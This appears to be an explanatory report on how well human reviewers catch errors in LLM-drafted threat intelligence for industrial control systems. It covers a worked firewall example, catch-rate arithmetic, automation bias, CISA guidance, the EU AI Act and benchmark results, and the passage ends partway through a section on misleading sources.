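# Human verification of AI-written threat intelligence for industrial control systems: what it catches and what it misses

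## Threat reports, industrial control systems and the human check

Power stations, waterworks and factories depend on computers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. The security teams that defend these computers read a steady flow of reports about attackers, and some now use large language models to summarise advisories, extract technical details and draft recommendations. A verification gate is a step at which a person must accept, correct or reject a model's draft before anyone uses it. Its value depends on how many wrong drafts the person stops, how many good ones they stop by mistake, and what a wrong draft would have done at the site. No published study appears to have measured how well people review model-written threat reports at an industrial site. Most of the evidence comes from office IT, small experiments and prototypes, and only partly applies to industrial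 sites.

### The plant and the people who watch it

Operational technology (OT) is hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, counts building automation systems, transport systems and industrial control systems (ICS) as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). An ICS consists of the controllers, sensors, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process.

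In a water utility's pumping station, for example, a sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends it as a signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC runs a program written by an engineer that uses the signal to switch the pumps on or off. A supervisory system sits above the controllers. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes it as a layer that gathers readings from many controllers and shows them to operators on screens. Operators use the same screens to send commands back to the controllers, for instance to stop a pump or change a target level.

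Engineers commonly sort this equipment into numbered levels using the Purdue model. *Adaptive Machine Learning based Cyber Threat Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Nasir, Lutui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with pumps and sensors at level 0, controllers at level 1, operator screens at level 2 and the corporate network at level 5. Attackers often get in at the top and work downwards, although in 2026 several went straight to controllers that water utilities had left reachable from the internet.

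A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts do not usually run the plant. Control engineers typically manage the control networks, as NIST notes, and their skills differ from those of IT staff. So the person who knows most about attackers is often not the person who knows what a given cable does.

### What a threat report contains

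Cyber threat intelligence (CTI) is assessed information about attackers, their methods and their traces, meant to guide defence. Assessment distinguishes it from raw data. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2016) reserves the word "intelligence" for threat information that someone has analysed, interpreted or enriched to support a decision.

A typical report mixes narrative with two sorts of technical detail. An indicator of compromise (IoC) is a trace that suggests an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). Security software can match thousands of indicators, but attackers can easily change them, for example by moving to another machine when an IP address is blocked. Behaviour is harder to change. Defenders describe it using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviours maintained by MITRE, a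 US non-profit organisation, with a separate part for ICS. Each ATT&CK technique has a number. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), for example, describes T0829, a sustained or permanent loss of reporting from equipment that forces operators to go and attend to it by hand. MITRE lists past attacks that had this effect and suggests mitigations, but notes that no standard detection method exists. When a model correctly tags a report with T0829, the SOC therefore learns what the attackers achieved but almost nothing about where to look for them.

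Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025), in *Frontline responders*, surveyed 52 ICS security professionals in two rounds and found that indicators developed for office IT often fitted industrial systems badly. In an office, a malware signature is fairly clear evidence of an attack. In a plant, the sign may be a slight drift in a sensor reading, which a failing instrument or an ordinary fluctuation can also cause. Of the 20 people in the second round, 95% wanted a human in the loop when indicators are detected. The survey was small, and all ten experts whom the researchers first approached for interviews or focus groups declined, several citing confidentiality. Because it collected opinions, it shows that practitioners want the human check but not how well they perform it.

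Defenders pass all this between organisations using STIX, a standard machine-readable format. The standards body OASIS approved the current version, 2.1, in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX)* describes the format as a graph. Some nodes represent concepts such as a campaign, an indicator or a course of action, and others represent observed facts such as a file or an address. The links between nodes have meanings such as "uses" or "attributed to", so a wrong link makes a false claim even when every node is right. OASIS also presents STIX as a way to drive automated defences within seconds, where people would need hours or days. That speed is attractive, but it removes the time in which somebody might notice a mistake.

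### From source to action in five stages

The example used from here on is invented, but its background is real. In April 2026 seven US agencies published the FBI's advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they updated in July. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, drew several key actions from the advisory, including searching logs for suspicious traffic on ports 44818, 2222, 102 and 502, especially from overseas hosting providers. A port number identifies the service that network traffic is meant for. Xcitium's *Iranian APT Group Hacks PLCs Across US Critical Infrastructure* lists port 502 as the port for Modbus TCP. Modbus is an old, simple protocol that controllers use to exchange readings and commands.

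In the invented case, a water utility gives an advisory of this kind to a language model. The model drafts a recommendation to block port 502 because attackers use it. The utility's Modbus traffic between the operator screen and the pumps also uses port 502.

The first stage in producing such a draft is collecting sources, where a model can search feeds, translate, rank items by relevance and discard duplicates. At this stage's gate, a person decides which sources deserve trust. Corroboration, meaning confirmation by a source other than the item's original one, matters most here because five news stories based on one advisory can look like five confirmations. NIST advises organisations that receive an alert from an unknown source to consider seeking independent confirmation before they act.

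The next step is to extract the facts, which are addresses, ports, techniques and affected products. Years before the present models, NIST called manual processing of indicators tedious, slow and error-prone, which largely explains why people want to automate it. The reviewer at this stage compares each extracted item with the passage it came from. In the example, the item is "attackers use port 502", which is correct.

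The third stage matches the facts to the site's equipment. A model can compare the extracted products and ports with the utility's inventory and list the controllers that might be exposed. It finds several that communicate over port 502, which is also correct according to the inventory. But the inventory may not record whether anyone can reach those controllers from the internet, so the person checking this stage needs to know the network.

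The model introduces the error at the fourth stage, when it recommends an action. A rule blocking port 502 on the internet-facing firewall would probably be sound, since strangers have no legitimate reason to send commands to pumps. The same rule on the firewall between the control room and the pumping stations would cut the utility off from its own equipment. The draft doesn't specify which firewall. A control engineer checking this stage would ask, and might choose a milder response. NIST notes that where service availability matters enough, suspicious activity might only trigger monitoring.

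Acting is the last stage, in which a technician, or software that takes in the recommendation directly, changes the firewall. At this gate, the reviewer approves one specific change. The reviewer can see exactly what will happen but may no longer see why, because the advisory's original wording has been lost by this point. At an early gate, the reviewer has the source but only a vague idea of the consequence.

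Nasir and colleagues describe a comparable five-step path, from signals in the plant to enforcement on devices. Across 34 papers, they found no approach that joined all five steps into one adaptive system. One open problem they singled out was translating general threat intelligence into instructions for particular industrial devices. The port 502 draft goes wrong in that translation, though their review covers machine learning broadly and does not test language-model drafts.

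### What a wrong action costs in a plant

If the reviewer approves the draft and the technician applies the rule to the inner firewall, the operator screen stops receiving readings and its commands no longer reach the controllers. The pumps can keep running because their controllers still hold their program. The nearest entry in the ATT&CK catalogue is MITRE's *Denial of View*, a temporary failure of communication between a device and its control source, during which the process may continue but nobody can see a change in its state. MITRE's entry is about attackers, but in this case the defenders would cause the failure themselves by following the draft.

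The harm from an hour without a view depends on the state of the water system. If the tank is half full and demand is steady, the hour may pass unnoticed. If a valve sticks in that hour, the operators learn of it late. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) warns of a further danger, that operators who have lost their view may be fooled into harmful actions. If the operators lose control as well, they cannot correct the process from their screens even if someone phones to tell them what is wrong. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) cites an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which an uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused massive damage.

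The attacks on US water utilities in 2026 give some idea of the stakes. According to MITRE, the attackers changed the passwords on controllers exposed to the internet, and the utilities could no longer monitor or control equipment such as water towers and lift stations. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) mentions flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. In its own alert on such attacks, CISA reported notices to boil drinking water and long periods of manual operation. These cases are at the severe end of the range of harm, since a mistaken firewall rule is far easier to undo than a changed password. They also show why the utility can't just ignore the advisory, and why a human check that stops a good warning can do harm too.

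In an office, the equivalent mistake usually means that some staff lose an application until someone reverses the rule. A plant has less room for error, as NIST's comparison of the two settings shows. Office security programmes put confidentiality first, then integrity and availability, while OT programmes put safety first, then availability. Rebooting, a routine fix in an office, may be unacceptable when a process runs continuously. Office components last three to five years and industrial ones commonly 10 to 15, with some systems in service for more than 20, so a plant may rely on software that its vendor no longer supports. If a change goes wrong at a remote pumping station, someone may have to drive there. Engineers must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead and test changes thoroughly first, so a draft that recommends "patch immediately" can be right about the vulnerability but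 still give them an instruction they can't use.

False alarms do harm in the same way. Asiri and colleagues point out that intrusion-prevention tools built for offices can misinterpret industrial protocols and trigger needless emergency shutdowns.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

Two measures describe how well a gate works. The catch rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer stops or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer stops. Neither means much alone, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, or avoid all false rejections by approving everything.

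In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Wrong drafts | Correct drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the gate | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Stopped | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Passed | 6 | 76 | 82 |

Of the 82 drafts that pass, 6 are wrong, which is 7.3% compared with 20% before review. The reviewer also rejects four good drafts. If the reviewer repairs the 14 bad drafts they catch instead of discarding them, 96 pass and the share of wrong drafts falls to 6.3%.

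In general, let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong on arrival, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. The share of wrong drafts among those that pass, when the reviewer discards whatever fails, is then

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Under this formula, the result depends heavily on the model's error rate. With the same reviewer, if 5% of the model's drafts are wrong, 1.6% of the reports that pass review are wrong. If half the drafts are wrong, that figure rises to 24%. A plant manager therefore needs to know the error rate of the incoming drafts, as well as the reviewer's catch rate, to judge how far to trust the reports that pass.

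A model's measured error rate also depends on whether a team counts items or drafts. If a draft has ten extracted items, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the draft has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

### Which errors a reviewer can see

A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors reviewers miss. Some errors are visible in the text itself, such as a port given as 502 in one paragraph and 520 in another, or an IP address that cannot exist. Any careful reader can find these, and software can find many of them.

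Reviewers can catch other errors only by finding the relevant passage in the source. If an advisory recommends that operators search their logs for traffic on port 502, and the draft misreports this as a recommendation to block the port, the draft can still be fluent and consistent. A citation check, an automatic test that the cited evidence exists, would not catch the error, because the advisory exists and mentions port 502.

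Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the plant. Suppose an AI-written draft reports an advisory faithfully, then adds its own recommendation to block a port that the utility's pumps depend on. That dependency isn't in the draft or the advisory. It may be in a network diagram, if the diagram is up to date, or the engineer who set up the link may know about it. NIST insists that control engineers help assess changes to operational technology (OT), together with security and IT staff, and this makes most sense as a defence against such errors.

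Suppose that of the 20 wrong drafts in the worked case, 8 have errors visible in the text, 7 misreport the source and 5 are wrong about the plant. A diligent SOC analyst who has never visited the pumping stations catches all 8 of the first group, 6 of the 7 and none of the 5. That makes 14 out of 20, the same 70% as before, but 5 of the 6 wrong drafts that pass are now the ones that could leave control room operators unable to see what the plant is doing.

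A second analyst with the same background would hardly help, because two people who lack the same knowledge do not miss errors independently. All five plant errors would pass again, whereas two independent reviewers who each caught 70% would let through fewer than two of the 20 wrong drafts. If the second reviewer were instead a control engineer who caught four of those five errors and rejected nothing else, two wrong drafts would remain among 78, or 2.6%. For a recommendation that affects the process, the reviewers' expertise probably matters more than their number.

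### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with the right knowledge may not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports, or leaves out, without enough checking. It leads reviewers to accept false claims and to overlook omissions.

An error of commission happens when a person follows wrong output despite having evidence against it. For example, the engineer has the network diagram open and it shows Modbus on the link to the pumps, but they approve the block anyway because the draft looks thorough and the last thirty drafts were fine. An error of omission happens when a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. For example, if the utility's inventory lacks its third pumping station, the draft may list only the other two as exposed, and the reviewer may confirm both without thinking of the third.

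Some missed errors come from a lack of information rather than automation bias. The SOC analyst who approves the port 502 draft has no way of knowing about the pumps, so a warning to be more sceptical would change little. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to compare people who receive the machine's output with similar people who do the same task without it.

The arithmetic above also leaves out omissions. The catch rate counts only the wrong items that the reviewer stops or corrects, so a pumping station missing from the draft doesn't affect it. A gate could score 100% on everything the model wrote and still let the utility overlook the one controller that the attackers can reach. To find such gaps, someone has to start from the advisory and the plant and check what the draft left out, which takes more effort than checking the draft line by line.

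## What official guidance and rules require a person to check

The two official texts that come closest to covering the checking of model-written threat reports don't set out a procedure for it. Nine cybersecurity agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025, but it is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight duties don't start until December 2027 and will probably not cover a tool that only drafts threat reports. Both texts are still useful, because the agencies put a limit on what a language model should decide and suggest where the human check belongs, and the Act sets out what an overseer must be able to do.

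### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NSA, the FBI, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security vendors contributed. The disclaimer reads, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary."

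The agencies organise their advice under four principles. Owners and operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff in them, ask whether a particular use of AI in OT is worthwhile, set up governance and testing, and build oversight and fail-safes into whatever they install.

The guidance covers AI that operators integrate into OT, and a tool that drafts threat reports is a borderline case. The agencies place language models mostly at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, the business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies' list of AI uses at those levels includes threat detection and deciding how to harden systems, which is close to turning an advisory into a recommendation. Their worked example, a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, has less in common with drafting threat reports. Its targets are 25%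 less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, none of which would show whether the staff notice a wrong prediction.

CISA and its partners set the strictest limit in a table of risks, where they warn that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They explain that a model can invent a plausible but false answer, and people who act on it may damage equipment, halt production or create unsafe conditions.

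"Safety" in the guidance always means physical safety, so the limit on models making safety decisions doesn't normally cover blocking a suspicious address, which is a security decision. The limit also applies only to making decisions, so a model can still draft a recommendation for a person to decide on. But some security changes have physical effects, such as a firewall rule that stops the control room from seeing plant data. The agencies' reason for the limit also applies to drafts, since a person who approves a false claim can do the same damage as a machine that acts on it. A cautious utility would therefore treat any recommendation that affects what operators can see or control as a safety decision.

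### Where the human check belongs

The agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which only make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control. They warn that problems with an active system can escalate before operators know about them, and they advise limiting such control unless a human is in the loop. If AI updates the control logic, they suggest triggers that bring in a person, such as a breached safety threshold or a conflicting reading from another sensor.

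Their advice for a passive system is simpler, which is to feed its recommendations into the plant's existing change management process. There, someone proposes a change, the people responsible assess it, and someone with authority approves and schedules it. Most threat-report tools are passive, so the engineers who judge other changes to the plant would also judge a recommendation to change a firewall, just before the change was made.

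Using change management to check AI-written drafts is attractive because the process already involves people who know the equipment, but it leaves much of the work unchecked. Change management starts when somebody proposes a change. If a model wrongly leaves a pumping station out of its draft, the draft contains no proposed change for that station, so the process never starts. The process also doesn't cover drafts that lead to no change, such as a summary for the SOC that wrongly describes an advisory as irrelevant.

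The agencies come closer to addressing that problem when they tell operators to learn how often an AI system gives false positives and false negatives, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 advisories a year, of which 20 concern equipment at the site. It flags 18 of those 20, but also flags 49 (5%) of the 980 irrelevant ones. Staff then receive 67 flagged advisories, of which only 27% are relevant, even though the model correctly rejected 95% of the irrelevant ones. Nobody sees the two relevant advisories it missed unless someone checks a sample of those it rejected.

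To match threats to a site's equipment well, a model needs the site's asset inventory and network diagrams. CISA and its partners list both among the data that attackers value most, and they advise against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside party. If a utility follows this advice and withholds the diagrams, the model will lack information about what depends on a given port. Someone who has the diagrams must then supply that information during review. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on the operator's own premises, which would ease the problem for utilities that can afford it.

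The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. A model on the business network could then read exported data, but a person would have to bring its recommendation into the plant. This is more reliable than an instruction to ask for approval, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to ask.

They recommend logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity clearly distinct from a human user's. A utility could also record the name of the person who approved each draft and what that person looked at. Without a record of what they looked at, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the approval was careful.

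### Skills and fail-safes

Human review works only while reviewers still have the skills to do it. The agencies warn that OT staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the system fails. They also warn that operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, which is an error of omission. The agencies propose training staff to check AI output against an independent source, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

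A reviewer can check a draft threat report against the original advisory and the traffic on the site's own network, which are the nearest equivalents to a physical measurement such as temperature. Doing this regularly maintains an analyst's skill at reading advisories, which would probably fade if the analyst read only drafts. CISA and its partners list maintaining human training, better error detection and more trust in the system as benefits of having a person in the loop. They give no measurements for any of these benefits, and the training benefit depends on the reviewer doing substantive checks before approving a draft.

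The advice on fail-safes is more concrete. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should set performance thresholds below which they stop using the AI. They should also add the new ways the AI can fail to their incident response plans. For a drafting tool, the fallback is processing advisories by hand, so the SOC needs to keep the original feeds and someone who knows how to rank advisories.

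A recommendation is harder to undo if software applies it automatically. A new firewall rule, for example, may cut the remote connection that an engineer would use to remove it. A utility that allows such automation needs a saved copy of the old configuration and a tested way to restore it on site.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a threat-intelligence tool?

The Act's human-oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law covers and that needs third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, which is the more likely route for a power or water company.

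According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines set three conditions that must all be met for the rule to apply. The system must be a safety component. It must help to manage or operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. And a government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same tool could therefore be covered at a large waterworks but not at a small one that no government has designated.

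Running an ordinary factory isn't on the Act's list of uses. The factory's machines could bring an AI system under the Act through product law, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to remove machinery from the products to which its oversight article applies directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. In any case, a tool that drafts threat reports is unlikely to be a safety component of a machine.

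For the waterworks, the answer depends on what counts as a "safety component". According to Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not operative rules. Even so, this one strongly supports excluding threat-intelligence tools.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an example close to AI-written threat intelligence, a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for suspicious activity and alerts security staff. The Commission does not class this system as high-risk because it serves only cybersecurity and runs independently of the OT that controls the grid. Both reasons also apply to a model that reads advisories and drafts reports for the SOC.

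A tool with more power might not be excluded. If the same software can push a rule to the firewall in front of the pumps, it no longer runs independently of the control systems. If operators also use it for advice on when to shut down a process, it no longer serves cybersecurity alone. Under the amended definition, a component can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to protect people and property or because its failure would endanger them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second criterion covers systems that seem to have nothing to do with safety. The definition would therefore include a cybersecurity tool whose malfunction could leave a town without safe water, even though a recital would exclude it.

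The Commission's examples leave unclear how much a human check affects whether a system counts as high-risk. The Commission classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, reasoning that this only enriches the operator's decision. Both descriptions could easily fit the same product. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports a stricter line on recruitment tools, which may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. That line concerns employment, but it gives utilities reason to doubt that an "approve" button is enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class.

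Another excluded example is a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages. The Commission reasons that a wrong warning creates no outage. That reasoning holds for warnings but not for an instruction to block a port that the plant needs, because following the instruction causes an outage.

None of these examples is legally binding. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment, and lawyers were still calling them a draft in November. In the general principles of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission also notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the current texts, a tool that only drafts reports for analysts is very probably not high-risk,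 but the classification of a tool that can act on the control network is uncertain.

### What Article 14 would require

If a tool did count as high-risk, its provider would have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

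Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to reject an AI system's output, but for most systems it does not require anyone to examine each output before it is used. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement and border control are exempt from this rule. The article has no comparable clause for infrastructure, and it does not specify what share of errors human reviewers must catch for any system.

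Awareness may also be the wrong remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an analyst may have forty drafts waiting, see the "accept" button before the evidence and never have visited the pumping station. The provider's warning about over-reliance changes none of those conditions. The awareness duty falls on the provider, although the utility controls most of them.

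A utility outside the Act's reach could still use the list to test its own review gate. The most revealing item is "stop in a safe state," because what it requires depends on what the tool does. Stopping a tool that only writes drafts just means that no new drafts arrive. But if the tool changes firewall rules, the utility has to decide, with a process engineer's input, whether the rules already applied should stay in force after the stop.

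### When the duties apply

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of the original 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because legislators set fixed dates instead of tying the start to the publication of technical standards.

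A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. That deadline could affect municipal waterworks, if they count as public authorities. A utility that installs a drafting tool in 2026 and later gives it control over a firewall should check whether that counts as a significant design change.

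Some parts of the Act already apply to a SOC that uses a language model, whatever the system's risk class. Under the amended Article 4, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, suited to the staff's knowledge and the context of use. The European Union softened this duty in July, so organisations no longer have to ensure a particular level of literacy. A short course on how models misread advisories would arguably satisfy the duty, but it doesn't require staff to check any particular draft.

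Providers of generative systems must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, though systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. If the mark survives copying into a report, it could help a later reviewer see that a model wrote the passage, but not whether the passage is correct.

### Matching the check to the action

Neither text gives a procedure for checking threat reports, so a utility has to build one from the agencies' general advice and its own knowledge of the plant. The sensible starting point is the action a draft proposes, because an error that could stop a pump needs more scrutiny than one that could lead to a wasted log search. A single approval step for both would be too slow for the log search or too weak for the pump shutdown.

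Reversing a change doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. An engineer can delete a firewall rule in a minute, but that doesn't undo the effects of an hour in which nobody saw the tank level. Stopping a process can be the safest choice or the most dangerous one, depending on what is in the pipes at the time.

Four kinds of staff can judge these things. The SOC analyst knows the threat and the source. The OT security engineer, where a utility has one, knows the control network and its firewalls. The process engineer knows what the equipment needs to run safely, and the shift operator knows what it is doing at that moment. The utility needs both the process engineer and the shift operator for the severe actions.

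The basis column covers the joint guidance, the AI Act and the NIST guide on OT security, though no row is based on a duty in the AI Act. The NIST guide recommends that control engineers help assess changes. "Inference" marks a judgement based on how plants work. Other binding rules, such as the EU's NIS2 directive and the NERC CIP standards for the North American grid, may add duties that the table does not include.

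| Action in the draft | Reversibility | Who can judge it | Check needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Nothing to undo if the search only reads stored logs | SOC analyst | Compare the search terms with the advisory; find out what normal traffic would also match | Inference |
| Block traffic at the boundary between the office network and the internet | Usually quick to undo | SOC analyst; OT security engineer if remote sites or vendors connect this way | Confirm the address or port in the source; look for legitimate connections that use it | Inference |
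| Change the firewall between IT and OT | Rule quick to undo; lost readings and commands are not | OT security engineer with process engineer; shift operator agrees the time | Compare the rule with recorded traffic as well as the diagram; prepare a way to restore the old rule on site | Guidance: change management (CISA) and engineers' assessment (NIST). Details are inference |
| Alter a controller | Possible with a tested backup; may need a site visit | Process engineer with OT security engineer; shift operator informed | Confirm model and software version; test away from the live process; check the backup | Guidance: change management (CISA), engineers' assessment and prior testing (NIST). Details are inference |
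| Isolate or stop a process | Varies; restart may be slow and harm may be permanent | Process engineer and shift operator, with the SOC advising on the threat | Confirm the threat from evidence other than the draft; confirm that the stopped or isolated state is safe now | Guidance: language models should not make safety decisions (CISA). Choice of people and checks is inference |

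## Benchmark evidence: the errors that model drafts contain

The work each of these checks takes depends on the number and kind of errors that reach the checker. The best figures come from benchmarks, which run models on fixed tasks and compare the output with an answer key. Nearly all concern office IT, and several tested models that are now out of date.

### Microsoft's test of a whole workflow

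*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts, who typically need several hours per incident. A model follows the same steps as the analysts. It first decides which of 488 articles deserve attention, then searches the web for more on the incidents in 55 articles, and finally drafts parts of a report. The experts' answer key for the drafting stage contains 1,310 indicators and 1,565 ATT&CK techniques. Another 412 articles test how well a model explains who attacked and how.

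The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on Microsoft's own security data. Newer models have overtaken all four, so the scores are out of date. They are still worth knowing in detail because few other tests follow the work from first reading to draft.

In triage, the models missed few relevant articles but accepted many irrelevant ones. Given a short description of each article, GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99 relevant ones. Its recall (the share of relevant articles that it accepted) was therefore 99%, and its precision (the share of accepted articles that were relevant) was 36%. GPT-4o spared the analysts 215 articles but missed one relevant article, while o3-mini spared them 262 but missed nine. o3-mini's result could be much worse for a utility if one of the nine missed articles concerned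 the utility's own controllers.

The models also gave each accepted article a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and matched the analysts' score 55% to 60% of the time. Under Microsoft's scoring rules, incidents involving industrial control systems get a 1 in eight of nine threat categories. But Chen and colleagues report no separate results for those incidents, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the models recognised them.

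The models did better at extracting indicators. Precision was 82% for GPT-4o, 85% for o3-mini, 88% for the further-trained GPT-4o and 69% for GPT-4o-mini. If errors are independent, GPT-4o's 18% error rate means that about 86% of drafts with ten indicators would contain at least one error for a reviewer to catch. The benchmark gives no recall for indicators, so it doesn't show how many the models left out.

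In one error that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a model reported the identifier of a software commit (a saved change to a program's source code) as the hash of a malicious file. Both can be strings of 40 hexadecimal characters, so the draft looks normal. A citation check would also miss the error, because the string does appear in the source article. An analyst who searched the site's computers for that hash would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that they were clean.

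The models did worst at naming ATT&CK techniques. GPT-4o had a precision of 28% and a recall of 23%. If those scores pool all 1,565 techniques in the answer key, it named about 355 correctly, missed about 1,210 and added roughly 920 wrong ones. o3-mini had higher precision (35%) but lower recall (18%). Further training on security data lowered GPT-4o's precision to 24%. One printed error pairs the number T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", but that number belongs to a technique for tampering with how network devices check logins.

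Narrative passages posed a different problem because they were clearer than they were accurate. On a five-point scale, o3-mini's accounts of the attackers scored 4.8 for clarity, 3.7 for accuracy and 3.0 for crediting sources. A reviewer who judges such a passage by how well it reads will trust it too much, and weak sourcing makes it harder to check. All the models were better at explaining how an attack happened than at explaining who was behind it.

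GPT-4o graded these passages. After two rounds of adjustment on about 100 examples, its agreement with human experts was over 95%. The attacker scores for o3-mini and the further-trained GPT-4o differ by no more than 0.001 on any of the six criteria. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so one column may be a copying error.

### Long reports and unreliable confidence

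Earlier studies reported better results for language models than this, partly because they used short texts. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, list studies that reported precision of 83% to 89% on inputs averaging between 18 and 106 words. Their own test used 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words, the longest more than 21,000. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to identify the attacking group, when the campaign began, which vulnerabilities were exploited and how the attackers got in.

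The models named the right group 87% to 89% of the time. They also found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities the attackers had exploited, but 28% to 33% of the vulnerabilities they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues blame the way such reports are written. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other methods the same group has used, and models confuse these with the campaign itself. At a plant, such a mistake could lead engineers to schedule an outage to patch a vulnerability that the attackers never used.

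Length is a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the study doesn't isolate its effect. The figures for short texts come from other researchers, who used different models and tasks.

The paper's evidence of inconsistency is weaker than its title suggests, at least when models extract information from reports. When the researchers ran the same extraction ten times, with settings meant to minimise randomness, the range they calculated for each score was at most 0.02 wide. The width reached 0.06 when the models answered from memory instead. Individual answers can still change while the average score stays steady, so one run may list a vulnerability that the next leaves out.

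A utility might want to send only a model's uncertain answers to a person, which works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Mezzi and colleagues could measure confidence for only one of their three models, GPT-4o. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.28 for vulnerabilities and 0.16 for attacking groups. This measure counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, though the researchers describe the models as overconfident. If the whole gap for vulnerabilities were overconfidence, answers with 90% confidence would be right about 62% of the time.

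Showing GPT-4o a few worked examples raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 67% to 74%, but also widened the confidence gap from 0.28 to 0.35, making the model's confidence a worse guide to which answers to check. A 2026 model may have a different gap, but a utility that plans to skip review of confident answers would need to measure it first.

### When the sources themselves mislead

A reviewer who compares a draft with its source will miss errors that come from the source itself or from conflicts between sources. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied such failures in general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and in specialised security agents. They had people help sort the failures because language models tend to rationalise their own output.

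One type of failure, called spurious correlation, occurs when a model connects things that merely resemble each other or appear together. For example, an agent blamed suspicious traffic in a financial network on the QakBot malware because the indicators looked similar, but the traffic came from a different malware family, IcedID. Spurious correlation affected 20% of the dataset for general-purpose models and 12% for the agents.

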